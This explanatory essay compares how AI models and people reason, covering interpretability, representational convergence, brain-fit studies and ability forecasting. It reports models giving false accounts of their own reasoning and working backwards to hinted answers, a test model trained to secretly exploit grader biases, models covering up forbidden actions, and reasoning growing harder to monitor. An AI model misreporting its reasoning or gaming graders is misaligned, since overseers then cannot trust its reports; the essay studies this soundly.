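Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, adds 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. The researchers found that the model uses two parallel paths. One estimates that the answer is near 92. The other uses the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the answer ends in 5, and the two results together give 95.

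The last-digit path was also active outside explicit arithmetic problems, such as when Claude was about to write the year in a reference to volume 36 of a journal whose volume numbers count up from 1959. When the researchers replaced the component for "6 plus 9" with the one for "9 plus 9", the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

The researchers then asked Claude how it had got 95. It replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. This is the school method, and they had found no sign of it in the model's activity. Their tools capture only a fraction of what the model computes, so they could have missed some form of carrying. Models may also use something like carrying on longer sums. *Close enough?* (2026) reports research that traced errors of 1 in ten-digit additions to noise in an internal carry signal. But there is no evidence that Claude added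 36 and 59 in the order it described.

Claude's training didn't require its explanation of addition to match the way it adds. Claude learned to explain addition by predicting explanations that people wrote, which nearly always describe carrying. It learned to add by predicting the numbers that follow sums, and any procedure that gave the right number would work. The loss compares each output with the text, but never compares an explanation with the activity that produced the answer. An accurate account of the two paths would even have raised the loss, because people seldom describe addition that way. Later training on ratings or rewards would probably not fix this, since a grader who can't see inside the model will mark the school method as a good explanation.

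A more charitable reading is that the model's explanation is a justification, which is often what "How did you get that?" asks for. The school method is a good reason to believe that 36 + 59 = 95, and it misleads only someone who takes it as a record of what happened. But when a model writes out its working before it answers, it can use the written steps to reach the answer.

Even the working a model writes out can be false. Anthropic found that when Claude was asked for the square root of 0.64, it did compute the square root of 64 as an intermediate step, as it wrote. But when asked for the cosine of a large number, it sometimes wrote that it had done a calculation of which the researchers could find no trace. If the question included a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards to find steps that would lead to the hinted value.

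### How well people report their own reasoning

People also give confident but false accounts of how they reached a decision. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) reviewed many experiments and concluded that people may have little or no direct access to their higher mental processes. In one experiment, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings in a row and strongly preferred the pair on the far right. None gave its position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it could have mattered. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people in this situation offer a plausible theory of why someone would make that choice, rather than observing their own reasoning. Claude similarly offered a plausible account of how someone would add.

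Not all psychologists accepted this bleak view. Hurlburt (1990), in *Sampling Normal and Schizophrenic Inner Experience*, describes a polarised debate between its supporters and Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon. Ericsson and Simon thought people could report reliably on what they were attending to at the time, especially if they spoke while they worked, as de Groot's chess players had done. The shoppers were a poor test by that standard, because they were explaining an influence they had never noticed.

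People can describe well how they add by carrying, because they learn it as a list of steps and attend to each one. A person who gave Claude's explanation would therefore usually be telling the truth. But people can't describe how they knew that 6 and 9 make 15, because the answer just comes to mind. Claude is most like them in this part of the task, since it also seems to have memorised the sums of single digits.

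## Do stronger systems become more like people?

Some of the differences between networks and people may disappear as networks improve. If there is one best way to recognise a dog, better networks should approach it, and evolution may already have brought the brain close to it. A network that recognises dogs in an odd way would then be further from the best method than the brain is.

Brain recordings gave this idea early support. Soon after AlexNet won the ImageNet contest, Daniel Yamins and colleagues compared image networks with neurons in the inferotemporal cortex of monkeys, a late stage of the brain's visual processing. Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, recount that units in networks trained to recognise objects responded to images much as these neurons did. A network trained only to name objects matched the neurons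 better than one trained directly to predict their activity.

Researchers compare a network with a monkey's brain by showing both the same images. For each recorded neuron, they fit a weighted sum of the activity in one layer of the network, then use it to predict the neuron's response to new images. For years, networks that named objects more accurately also predicted neurons better, and their mistakes became more like people's.

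### One picture of the world

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that capable networks are also becoming more like each other, even when one learns from pictures and another from text. A *representation* is the list of numbers that a network produces internally for an input. Huh and colleagues conjecture that networks trained on either pictures or text will develop similar representations because both kinds of data describe the same world, as a photograph of a dog and a sentence about the dog do. A brain that learned from that world might also develop similar representations.

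To compare two networks' representations, researchers compare the relations between items in each network rather than the individual numbers, because the seventeenth number in one network has nothing to do with the seventeenth in another. Suppose two networks process the same four pictures, and the distances between the pictures' representations in each network are as follows (the numbers are invented).

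| Pair | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Cat and dog | 1 | 3 |
| Car and van | 2 | 1 |
| Dog and car | 4 | 7 |
| Cat and car | 5 | 10 |
| Dog and van | 6 | 8 |
| Cat and van | 7 | 11 |

*Representational similarity analysis* ranks the pairs from closest to furthest in each network and correlates the rankings. Four of the six pairs differ by one place, so the correlation is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \times (1+1+1+1)}{6 \times (6^2 - 1)} \approx 0.89.$$

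Another measure, *mutual nearest neighbours*, lists the *k* items closest to each item in each network and calculates the share that appear on both lists. With *k* = 1 the score here is a perfect 1, because in both networks the cat and dog are closest to each other, as are the car and van. Two networks can therefore have identical nearest neighbours even when the distances between items differ.

Huh and colleagues took 1,024 Wikipedia pictures with their captions and compared each picture's ten nearest neighbours in an image network with its caption's ten nearest neighbours in a language model. The better the language model was at language, the more neighbours matched, but the agreement was modest. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) give a score of 0.135 for one such pair of models, compared with about 0.01 by chance. A score of 0.135 means that the two models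 shared, on average, between one and two neighbours out of ten.

### How much of the agreement is real

Some similarity scores rise with network size even when there is no underlying similarity. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two causes. Larger networks represent each input with a longer list of numbers, and several measures give higher scores to longer lists even if the numbers are random. Larger networks also have more layers. Researchers usually compare every pair of layers and report the best match, and the more pairs they compare, the more likely it is that the best match is high by chance.

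To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to the pictures, and repeated the whole comparison many times. They took the score *τ* that only about 5% of the shuffled comparisons exceeded, and rescaled the real score *s*:

$$s' = \max\!\left(\frac{s - \tau}{1 - \tau},\, 0\right)$$

If the real score is 0.5 and *τ* is 0.4, the corrected score is 0.17. After this correction, the correlation between a model's language ability and its agreement with image networks fell from 0.86 to 0.45 on a popular measure of overall similarity, but stayed near 0.85 on a measure of nearest neighbours. Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks are converging on which items are close to each other, but not on the distances between them.

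Koepke and colleagues doubt that even the neighbours agree in detail. In a small collection, a picture of a car may have the same nearest neighbour in two models because there is only one other car. In a larger one, its nearest neighbour in the image network may be a car in the same pose, while in the language model it is a caption that names the same make. When the researchers enlarged the collection to 15 million items, the score for agreement between image networks and language models on the ten nearest neighbours dropped from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of image networks and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections, so the measure itself still worked.

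Agreement between pictures and text did hold steady when the neighbourhood grew with the collection to stay at 1% of it. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 is also about 1%, so the agreement that survived Gröger's correction is probably of this coarse kind. Models trained on text and on pictures seem to agree that cars belong with cars, but they arrange the cars differently. The trend has also weakened, as recent language models that do better on tests of reasoning and knowledge do not match image networks correspondingly better.

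Some similarity between networks also comes from sources other than learning about the world. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that language models with random weights had more similar representations (0.864) than trained ones (0.612), presumably because they share a design. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) did find evidence of convergence in networks that predict how a scene will change, though the networks' design limited how far they converged. Even if networks do converge on one representation, it need not be the human one.

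### Learning the rule before the exceptions

The strongest recent likeness between people and networks comes from very small networks. For *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks* (November 2026), Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues asked 207 people to sort cartoon bugs into "good" and "bad". There were eight kinds of bug, which differed in their wings, antennae and body pattern. Sorting by one feature, such as the wings, gave the right answer for six kinds and the wrong answer for the other two. People learned by trial and error over 240 trials. For each person, the researchers trained a network with 32 hidden units on the same bugs in the same order.

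People and networks both tended to learn the simple rule first and the exceptions later, if at all. When the mix of rule-following bugs and exceptions stayed constant, people got only 44% of the exceptions right in the first block of trials, which is worse than guessing, because they were applying the rule to the exceptions too. The order of the examples affected people and networks in the same direction. The table gives the share of learners that had learned both the rule and the exceptions by the final test.

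| Order of examples | People | Networks |
|---|---|---|
| Rule first, exceptions added gradually | 65.3% | 51.4% |
| Constant mix | 44.4% | 41.3% |
| Many exceptions first, then fewer | 19.4% | 29.2% |

Part of this match comes from fitting the networks to human data. The researchers chose the networks' learning rate, the amount of noise in their activity and the share of random answers (30%) to reproduce people's average accuracy on rule-following bugs and exceptions. A learner's strategy depends heavily on those two accuracies. But introducing the exceptions gradually helped networks learn them in 34 of the 35 settings the researchers tried, so that effect did not depend on the fitting. The study is good reason to think that gradient descent and human learning both favor simple rules. It provides little evidence about stronger systems, because a network with 32 hidden units is weaker than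 almost any in use.

### A peak at 70% accuracy

Linsley and colleagues found that the early trend in image recognition has reversed. They first looked at Brain-Score, a public ranking of networks by how well they predict brain recordings and behaviour. As accuracy on ImageNet rose to about 70%, the best networks came to explain about half of the variation in the responses of inferotemporal neurons, but networks with higher accuracy predicted those responses less well.

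They then tested hundreds of networks on a second set of recordings, from monkeys that looked at different parts of the same scene. Of these networks, 111, or 30%, named objects as accurately as people. The fit to the neurons again rose and then fell as accuracy increased. EVA-02, a 2023 network that was more accurate than people, fitted the neurons no better than MobileNetV3, a 2019 network. Higher accuracy and more training data went with a better fit among the less accurate networks, but none of the factors the researchers examined, including size, design and training data, did so among the more accurate ones.

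A third comparison examined which parts of a picture matter to people and to networks. In an online game called ClickMe, people highlighted the regions they thought were most useful for recognising an object. The researchers then calculated how strongly each pixel affected a network's decision, using the same kind of gradient that an attacker uses to build an adversarial example. A network trained to resist such attacks matched people best, capturing about half of the variation in the human maps. The match dropped steeply among more accurate networks, which often relied on backgrounds or even watermarks.

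The researchers reversed the drift by adding the human maps to training. The network had to name the object and also make its own map resemble the one people had drawn. This method, called harmonization, produced networks that used more humanlike regions and responded to adversarial changes more as people do. They also predicted inferotemporal neurons better, even though the training included no brain recordings. In his doctoral thesis, *Sparks of Explainability* (Fel, 2024), Thomas Fel reports that training networks to imitate human explanations also raised their accuracy. If so, the most accurate networks use unusual cues because ordinary training doesn't discourage it, not because accuracy requires them.

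### A fall or a plateau

Other large comparisons found no fall. *Alignment between Brains and AI* (2025) compared 594 image networks with human brain recordings and found a correlation of 0.53 between ImageNet accuracy and fit to the brain, with smaller gains at higher accuracy. Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf (2026), in *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex*, tested over 600 networks on eight sets of recordings from monkeys and people. They described the fit *S* with a curve that in its simplest form is

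$$S = E - A\,X^{-\alpha},$$

where *X* is the amount of training data, computation or network size, and *E* is the level at which the fit stops improving. If *α* is 0.5, a hundred times more data removes nine-tenths of the remaining gap. With positive *A* and *α*, such a curve can level off but cannot fall, so fitting it could not have revealed a decline. But the researchers also checked it against twelve networks they had left out, most of them very large, and these followed the curves.

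The two findings conflict less than they appear to. Linsley and colleagues drew their trend through the networks with the best fit at each level of accuracy, whereas the correlations include every network, so the best fit could get worse while the average improves. Gokce and colleagues found a correlation of 0.67 among ImageNet networks with at least 40% accuracy, but that range includes much of the rise before 70% and could hide a fall after it. Averaging over many brain areas could also hide a fall in one of them. Whichever finding is right, more accuracy now brings little or no extra resemblance to the brain.

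The measure may be too lenient to settle the matter. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026) found that the best networks predicted a person's brain activity at least as well as another person's brain did. This is probably because a weighted sum of thousands of units can imitate a brain's activity without sharing its representations, rather than because the network works more like that person's brain than another human brain does.

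Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, tested this worry on judgments of similarity. People had seen millions of sets of three pictures and chosen the odd one out. Avitan and Golan fitted 20 networks to these choices, then used one network at a time to generate artificial choices that were as variable as human ones. They fitted all 20 networks to the artificial choices and checked whether the network that had generated them predicted them best. Even with millions of choices, it did so less than 80% of the time. When the data come from a real brain, which isn't among the candidates, the best-fitting network is even less certain to have the right representations.

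### Shared mistakes

Mistakes offer a comparison that needs no fitted weights. Suppose a person and a network each name 80% of a set of distorted photographs correctly. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would be right on 64% of the photographs and both wrong on 4%, so they would agree on 68% by chance. *Error consistency* measures agreement beyond that:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{observed}} - c_{\text{chance}}}{1 - c_{\text{chance}}}$$

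If they actually agree on 84% of the photographs, *κ* is (0.84 − 0.68)/0.32 = 0.5. Two people typically reach only about 0.39 on photographs like these, so a network shouldn't have to reach 1 to count as humanlike.

*Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) compared networks with people on photographs grouped by how hard people found them. No network was as consistent with people as people were with each other. Networks trained on pictures together with text came closest across levels of difficulty, as CLIP did when researchers scrambled local shapes. On moderately hard photographs, several networks nearly matched people on another measure, how often two observers who are both wrong give the same wrong answer.

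The training objective affects such results. A network can learn to name what a picture shows, or learn which pictures are likely to occur at all. Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, trained one design on mixtures of the two by maximising

$$L = \alpha\,c\,L_{\text{pictures}} + (1 - \alpha)\,L_{\text{names}},$$

where *α* runs from 0 to 1 and *c* keeps the two parts at a comparable scale. They tested 11 mixtures on six comparisons with people, including error consistency, the ClickMe maps and the conflict between shape and texture. The most humanlike network was never at either extreme. That alone is weak evidence, since nine of the 11 mixtures lie between the extremes. If *α* made no difference, all six winners would still fall there about 30% of the time. The better evidence is that the winners tended to cluster near the middle.

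Training directly on brain recordings also helps, but only slightly. When Gokce and colleagues did this alongside ordinary training, one network's average fit rose from 0.529 to 0.535 and its accuracy fell from 78.3% to 76.9%.

### Equal scores on psychological tests

Two studies from 2026 compared people with commercial AI models on tasks where both did well. *Process Matters More Than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines* (Rmus, Hardy and colleagues, 2026) tested 97 people and agents built on GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 short tasks, mostly from psychology. Three of the four researchers work for Proof of Human, a company that tries to tell people from machines and so has an interest in finding that it can be done.

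On 13 tasks, the scores of people and agents did not differ significantly. The researchers then trained a classifier to tell the two apart by their behaviour during each task. It could use whether a player in a gambling task stayed with a deck of cards after a win and left it after a loss, or the order of clicks in the kind of picture puzzles websites use to block bots. The classifier's AUC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, averaged 0.88 across the 13 tasks, compared with 0.55 using scores alone.

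The low figure is expected, because the researchers chose these 13 tasks for their matching scores. The high figure is informative, but some of it may reflect how the agents took part. An agent received a screenshot and returned one action at a time, without a hand to move or a continuous view of the screen. An unusual order of clicks could come from this setup or from a different way of solving the puzzle.

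Training on human choices narrowed the gap. Other researchers had trained Centaur, a language model, on more than ten million choices from psychology experiments. On three tasks that could be written as text, its behaviour differed from people's by an average of 0.44 standard deviations, compared with 1.07 to 1.65 for the three commercial models. Rmus and colleagues then trained models to match the human statistics for a task directly, such as how often people switch decks. This cut the difference to 0.22 on that task. On a task the model had not trained on, the difference was 0.66, still smaller than for the commercial models. Much of what the models had learned was therefore particular habits rather than the processes that produce them in people.

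### Puzzles with several right answers

In *Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems* (September 2026), Wang, Insulla and Montanari studied which right answer a solver chooses when a puzzle has several. Their main set had 100 easy puzzles, each with three to eight right answers, such as making 24 from four numbers or filling in any one legal entry in a Sudoku grid. The researchers recruited 521 people for the whole study and gave each puzzle 100 times to each of three models.

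They measured variety by normalised entropy. If a puzzle has *m* right answers and a share *p<sub>i</sub>* of the correct responses give answer *i*, it is

$$H = \frac{-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i}{\ln m}.$$

*H* is 0 if every response is the same and 1 if all the answers are equally common. If four answers are chosen 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% of the time, *H* is 0.68.

| Puzzle | People | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
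|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make 24 | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| Shortest path through a maze | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.39 | 0.49 |
| Rooks that don't attack each other | 0.91 | 0.28 | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| Minesweeper | 0.93 | 0.21 | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| Sudoku | 0.91 | 0.02 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| Average | 0.82 | 0.29 | 0.48 | 0.45 |

The entropy figures compare many different people with one model that answers repeatedly. A person who could attempt the same Sudoku a hundred times, with no memory of earlier attempts, might also fill in the same square nearly every time. The figures therefore don't show that a model is more predictable than an individual, but they do show that a thousand copies of one model would give less varied answers than a thousand people.

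That objection doesn't explain why the models resembled one another more than they resembled people. Three models with fixed habits could easily have differed from one another, but these tended to favour the same answers. Telling a model to answer as a person would, or letting it reason for longer, did not consistently make its answers more like people's.

Models and people also responded to different changes. Shading some squares or mirroring the board changed the models' choices a great deal. Shading affected people less and mirroring hardly affected them, but their choices depended more on the puzzle they had just solved. People took the longest on arithmetic, while the models wrote the least reasoning for it and the most for mazes. Within each kind of puzzle, however, the ones that were harder for people were largely harder for the models too.

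### Why most of these results don't conflict

Most of these findings are compatible because they measure different things. A network's fit to neurons depends on what information someone could extract from its activity, not on how the network uses that information. An agent could represent traffic lights much as people do and still click on them in an unusual order. Five hundred people could see a Sudoku grid the same way and still fill in different squares. The findings do conflict on whether the fit to the brain falls or levels off in the most accurate networks. To settle this, researchers would need to test the same networks on the same recordings with the same method.

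Both matched-performance studies show that the gap remains in models that score as well as people, but neither followed models over time, so they can't show whether it is growing or shrinking. Training on human data has narrowed such gaps more reliably than general improvement has, but part of the benefit can be lost on measures the training didn't cover. Networks trained on maps of the regions people found useful for recognition also became better at predicting neurons' responses. Models trained to copy people's habits in one psychological task were less humanlike in the next task, though still closer to people than the commercial models were.

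## Interpreting and forecasting behaviour that follows an unfamiliar procedure

A model can match people's scores while using a different procedure, so its scores alone are a weak basis for predicting what it will do next. A description of what happens inside the model might be a better basis. People write such descriptions in human concepts, for example that one part of a network detects song titles and another tracks the king's safety. A probe can confirm only a concept that someone has already named, as the AlphaZero studies showed. Many researchers therefore start with a single unit of a network, collect the inputs that activate it most, and ask what those inputs have in common.

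### Neuron 221

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied BERT, a Google language model that turns each sentence into 768 numbers. They treated each number as the activity of one neuron. Among 164,246 questions from the website Quora, those that most activated neuron 221 included questions about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears, so the obvious label for the neuron was "song titles".

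But in sentences from Wikipedia, the same neuron responded most to events introduced by a date, such as an RAF pilot ramming a German bomber on 15 September 1940. In novels, it responded most to people taking things out of a pocket, coat or briefcase. A label based on any one of the three collections does not describe what the neuron responded to most in the other two.

To find out how common this was, the researchers used 624,712 sentences from Quora, online novels and two collections of Wikipedia text. They picked 25 neurons at random and found the ten sentences that activated each one most. They did the same for 33 random directions, which are randomly weighted sums of all 768 numbers, and drew 29 sets of ten sentences at random. Two people looked for a pattern in each set. They knew which collection the sentences came from, but not whether the sentences had been chosen for high activity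 or at random.

Both people found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons, 82% of those for random directions and 14% of the random sets. Each neuron showed an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four collections. Since random directions looked as meaningful as neurons, a clear pattern in a neuron's top ten sentences is little evidence that the network uses the neuron to represent that pattern.

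The patterns come from how BERT arranges sentences. It gives similar sentences similar numbers, so the ten sentences furthest out in any direction often resemble each other. Each collection also occupies its own region, so the sentences furthest out in the same direction differ from one collection to the next. Similarly, people in Italy's northernmost villages speak German and many in Finland's speak Sámi, although latitude doesn't measure language. Some patterns also came from the people looking for them. One annotator reported 40 patterns in 25 sets, and another reported 23 in 40.

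Bolukbasi and colleagues found some directions that kept their meaning across collections. They sorted each collection into five equal groups by how strongly the sentences activated a neuron, then counted a given word in each group. Five counts can come in 120 orders, and only two rise or fall steadily, so a steady trend would appear by chance in 1.7% of cases. Within single collections, 23–30% of neuron-word pairs showed a steady trend. In all four collections at once, 1.9% of pairs showed one, compared with about one in 13 million expected by chance. BERT's neurons therefore carry some information that holds across different kinds of text, but reading the ten sentences that most activate a neuron in one collection is a poor way to find it.

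### Neurons that can be named

A year earlier, Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues had proposed in *Zoom In* (2020) that image networks contain features a person can understand, that the weights connect these features into small circuits, and that similar features form in different networks. Their best examples were curve detectors, which they found in several networks. Besides looking at the images that activated these detectors most, they tested them on artificial curves at different angles and traced how the weights built the detectors from simpler line detectors.

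They also reported neurons that no single label fit, including one that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. They attributed this to *superposition*, in which a network with more concepts than neurons stores several unrelated concepts in the same neurons. Many researchers then stopped studying neurons directly and trained *sparse autoencoders*, second networks that represent the first one's activity as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary.

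Cammarata has since changed his mind about superposition. He and Olah had described a car detector that seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons, and they thought later neurons recovered the car from that mixture. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Cammarata writes that nothing in the network reads the car signal from the dog neurons. He also retrained the same image network with newer design features. In the retrained version, 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original. From preliminary checks of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main function, counting strong positive and strong negative activity separately, and that only 2–4% remain unexplained. He calls this a working hypothesis and says the figures depend on the chosen thresholds.

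A companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tests descriptions of neurons by using them to make predictions. Language models wrote a short description of each neuron in a newer Qwen model. Given only the description, another model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. The descriptions could also be used to write new text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of ten billion tokens.

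The result on new text is more convincing, because a label that fitted only the inspected examples would have failed there. The 95% figure is less impressive, since random text is rarely related to what a neuron detects. Tigges and colleagues also concede that some neurons have several unrelated roles, such as a neuron for Colorado with a rare second role involving tornadoes. Both studies come from Goodfire, an interpretability company that has an interest in networks being legible. Even if both studies are right, naming every neuron would not explain what groups of neurons compute together, such as the circles that Llama uses to add months.

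### Artefacts or real features

When a network relies on a pattern that people can't see, the pattern may be a real feature of the world or a product of the network itself. The philosopher Cameron Buckner raised this problem in *Understanding adversarial examples requires a theory of artefacts for deep learning* (2020), responding to the experiment with relabelled photographs by Ilyas and colleagues. The faint patterns that the network learned from those photographs could be features of cats that human eyes miss or artefacts of the way networks process pictures.

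An artefact can be useful to people who understand its cause. The pitch of an ambulance's siren drops as the ambulance passes, even though the siren itself doesn't change, and someone who knows why can use the drop to calculate the ambulance's speed. Someone who thought the drop was a property of sirens would wrongly expect to hear it from a parked ambulance. Buckner argued that researchers need a similar account of where networks' patterns come from before they treat them as discoveries or discard them.

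Such an account can develop when researchers change how they measure or where the images come from. In medical imaging, this showed that the signs of sex in retinal photographs were real and that some cues in chest X-rays came only from the hospital. Nobody has yet done this thoroughly for the faint patterns in the cat photographs.

Weatherby, Shoemaker and Recht are much more sceptical. In *Reify This* (2026), written after Pope Leo XIV called for interpretability research in an encyclical, they argue that the field treats abstractions and statistical artefacts "as if they were concrete realities". The labels people gave to random directions in BERT are a good example of that mistake. The objection works less well against the Othello network, where changing the record of a single disc changed which moves the network predicted. Something inside the network functioned as a board, even if "board"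 isn't the perfect name for it.

Another dispute is about the standard people use to judge machines. Buckner coined the word *anthropofabulation* in 2013, in work on animals, for measuring other minds against an inflated idea of human competence. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) gives an example from grammar. A critic might demand near-perfect accuracy from a network before crediting it with humanlike competence, while excusing people's grammatical mistakes as slips.

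Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, name two human-centred errors. *Auxiliary oversight* is assuming that a system which fails a test lacks the ability being tested, when something incidental, such as the answer format, may have caused the failure. *Mechanistic chauvinism* is dismissing a system's success because its procedure differs from a person's. An example would be denying that Llama can add because it uses circles instead of carrying.

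Their warning is sound, but a difference in procedure can still matter, as KataGo's losses in games involving rings of stones showed. An objection to the procedure is fair if it identifies cases where the answers will differ. Excusing a failure can also lead to bad predictions. *Language Models as Models of Language* suggests discounting some of a network's errors if competing circuits interfere with an ability it has. Leela's overridden chess moves fit that description, and one could reasonably credit the network with finding the winning line, but anyone predicting its next move should still expect it to play the wrong one.

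### Translating activity into text

For years Anthropic's interpretability team tried to explain completely how a network works by breaking it into understandable parts and describing how they interact. Lindsey (2026) reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* on 3 December that the team now concentrates on safety work likely to prove useful within six to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change a year earlier, which Smith and colleagues describe in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* as a turn away from "ambitious reverse-engineering".

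Lindsey gives practical reasons. A complete account has proved difficult, and investigators need answers now about models that have attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. Written reasoning is also becoming less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Translating internal activity into text has proved easier, and Anthropic already uses tools that do this in monitors, though the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a main defence.

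Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe one way to do the translation. They start with two copies of the model under study. The first receives the model's activity at one token, a list of numbers *h*, and writes a short text *z*. The second receives only the text and tries to rebuild the numbers. Training lowers the error

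$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - R(z) \rVert^2,$$

where *R*(*z*) is the second copy's reconstruction. A text that leaves out what the activity contains makes the numbers harder to rebuild. After training, the reconstructions captured 60–80% of the variation in the activity.

This objective doesn't require the text to be readable or true. In some early runs, the text became gibberish even as the reconstructions improved. The researchers prevented this by first training both copies on summaries that another Claude model had written, which gave the translations a human vocabulary. Paraphrasing the texts or translating them into French made the reconstructions only slightly worse, so the copies probably weren't passing much information in code.

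The method has an advantage over asking a model to explain itself, as Anthropic did with 36 + 59, because its training compares the translations with the model's activity, though only loosely. The translations still contain many false statements. When the model reads a text about a Korean dynasty, for example, the translation might name a king whom the text never mentions. Claims about general themes were more often right than specific details, and so were claims that recurred over several tokens. But the researchers could check only claims about the text the model had read, not claims about what the model was doing with it.

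In one test, language models acting as auditors had to find out what was wrong with a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. Researchers had trained it on invented documents listing 52 supposed biases in the systems that grade AI answers, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes, and then trained it to exploit most of them secretly. Auditors given translations of the model's activations could identify the cause without seeing the training data. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. Translations from a later layer, however, mentioned individual biases but not the grading systems behind them.

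The translations also cannot yet show the geometry of a network's activity or the algorithm it runs, so they would not have revealed the circles that Llama uses to add. Some information may be impossible to express in words. Describing each token's activity takes about 500 tokens, and the researchers consider it impractical to translate every token of a record longer than about ten thousand tokens.

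### What people infer from one answer

Most users never look inside a model, so they guess what it can do from its answers to a few questions. Keyon Vafa, Ashesh Rambachan and Sendhil Mullainathan measured these guesses in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024). They collected about 19,000 examples, across 79 tasks, of how people changed their expectations about one question after learning whether a model had answered another correctly. People generalised in consistent ways that the researchers could predict. The models of the time often didn't perform as people expected, and where mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than less capable ones on the questions people chose to give them.

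A better model can do more damage, as in this invented example. Suppose a right answer gains 1 point and a wrong one loses 10. People can see that a weak model is weak, so they give it only 20 questions out of 100. It gets 19 right and 1 wrong, for a total of 9 points. A stronger model gives impressive answers to hard questions, so people trust it with all 100. It gets 80 right and 20 wrong, for a total of −120 points.

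The same year, in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Lexin Zhou and colleagues compared successive models from three families on tasks such as addition and anagrams. Questions that people found harder were generally harder for the models too, but the models weren't fully reliable even on the easiest questions. Early models often avoided questions they couldn't answer, while later ones more often gave plausible wrong answers, and people checking the answers frequently missed the errors.

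These results describe models from 2024 and before. Current models make far fewer mistakes on such tasks, and in the 2026 study of puzzles with several right answers, the puzzles of each kind that people found harder were largely harder for the models too. But models still fail in strange ways. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe Claude Opus 4.6 repeatedly answering 48 to a problem although its own written calculations kept producing 24. They suspected that it had memorised problems with wrong answers. A person who had worked out 24 several times would write it down, so nobody watching the calculation would expect 48. This single example does not show how often such failures happen.

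Describing questions more carefully than people do by intuition may improve forecasts. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), Zhou and colleagues rated questions on 18 scales, such as how much knowledge or reasoning they demand. They could then use a model's results at each level of these scales to predict its success on individual questions, including questions from new kinds of task. This method helps with abilities that the scales cover, but it can't detect a weakness that nobody has thought to rate, such as KataGo's trouble with rings.

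### Why abilities can appear suddenly

Forecasting a model that doesn't exist yet is harder still, although one of its properties has been fairly easy to predict. Its average loss on the next token falls smoothly as developers use more computation *C*. A common approximation is

$$L \propto C^{-\alpha}.$$

With *α* = 0.05, ten times the computation lowers the loss by about 11%. The curve is smooth partly because the loss is an average over very many predictions of every kind, so a sudden gain in one skill barely changes it.

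In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), Deep Ganguli and colleagues gave three-digit addition as an example of an ability that improves abruptly as models grow. Versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion weights got under 1% of the sums right. A version with 13 billion got 8%, and the full model, with 175 billion, got 80%. Someone who had tested only the small versions would have had little reason to expect the large one to add.

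Steady improvement on each step can produce a jump like this in performance on a task with several steps. If a task requires *n* independent steps to be correct, and a model gets each one right with probability *p*, it completes the task with probability *p<sup>n</sup>*.

| Accuracy per step | Ten-step task | Hundred-step task |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% |
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% |
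| 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

As accuracy per step rises from 90% to 99%, success on a ten-step task rises from 35% to 90%. Someone who tested the model on a hundred-step task at 90% and again at 95% would see it fail both times, even though its error rate per step had halved.

In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues called abilities *emergent* if they were absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps in ability came from the choice of measure. On one large collection of tasks, over 92% of the emergent abilities appeared under two measures, neither of which gave partial credit. When the researchers gave partial credit for arithmetic, progress looked smooth.

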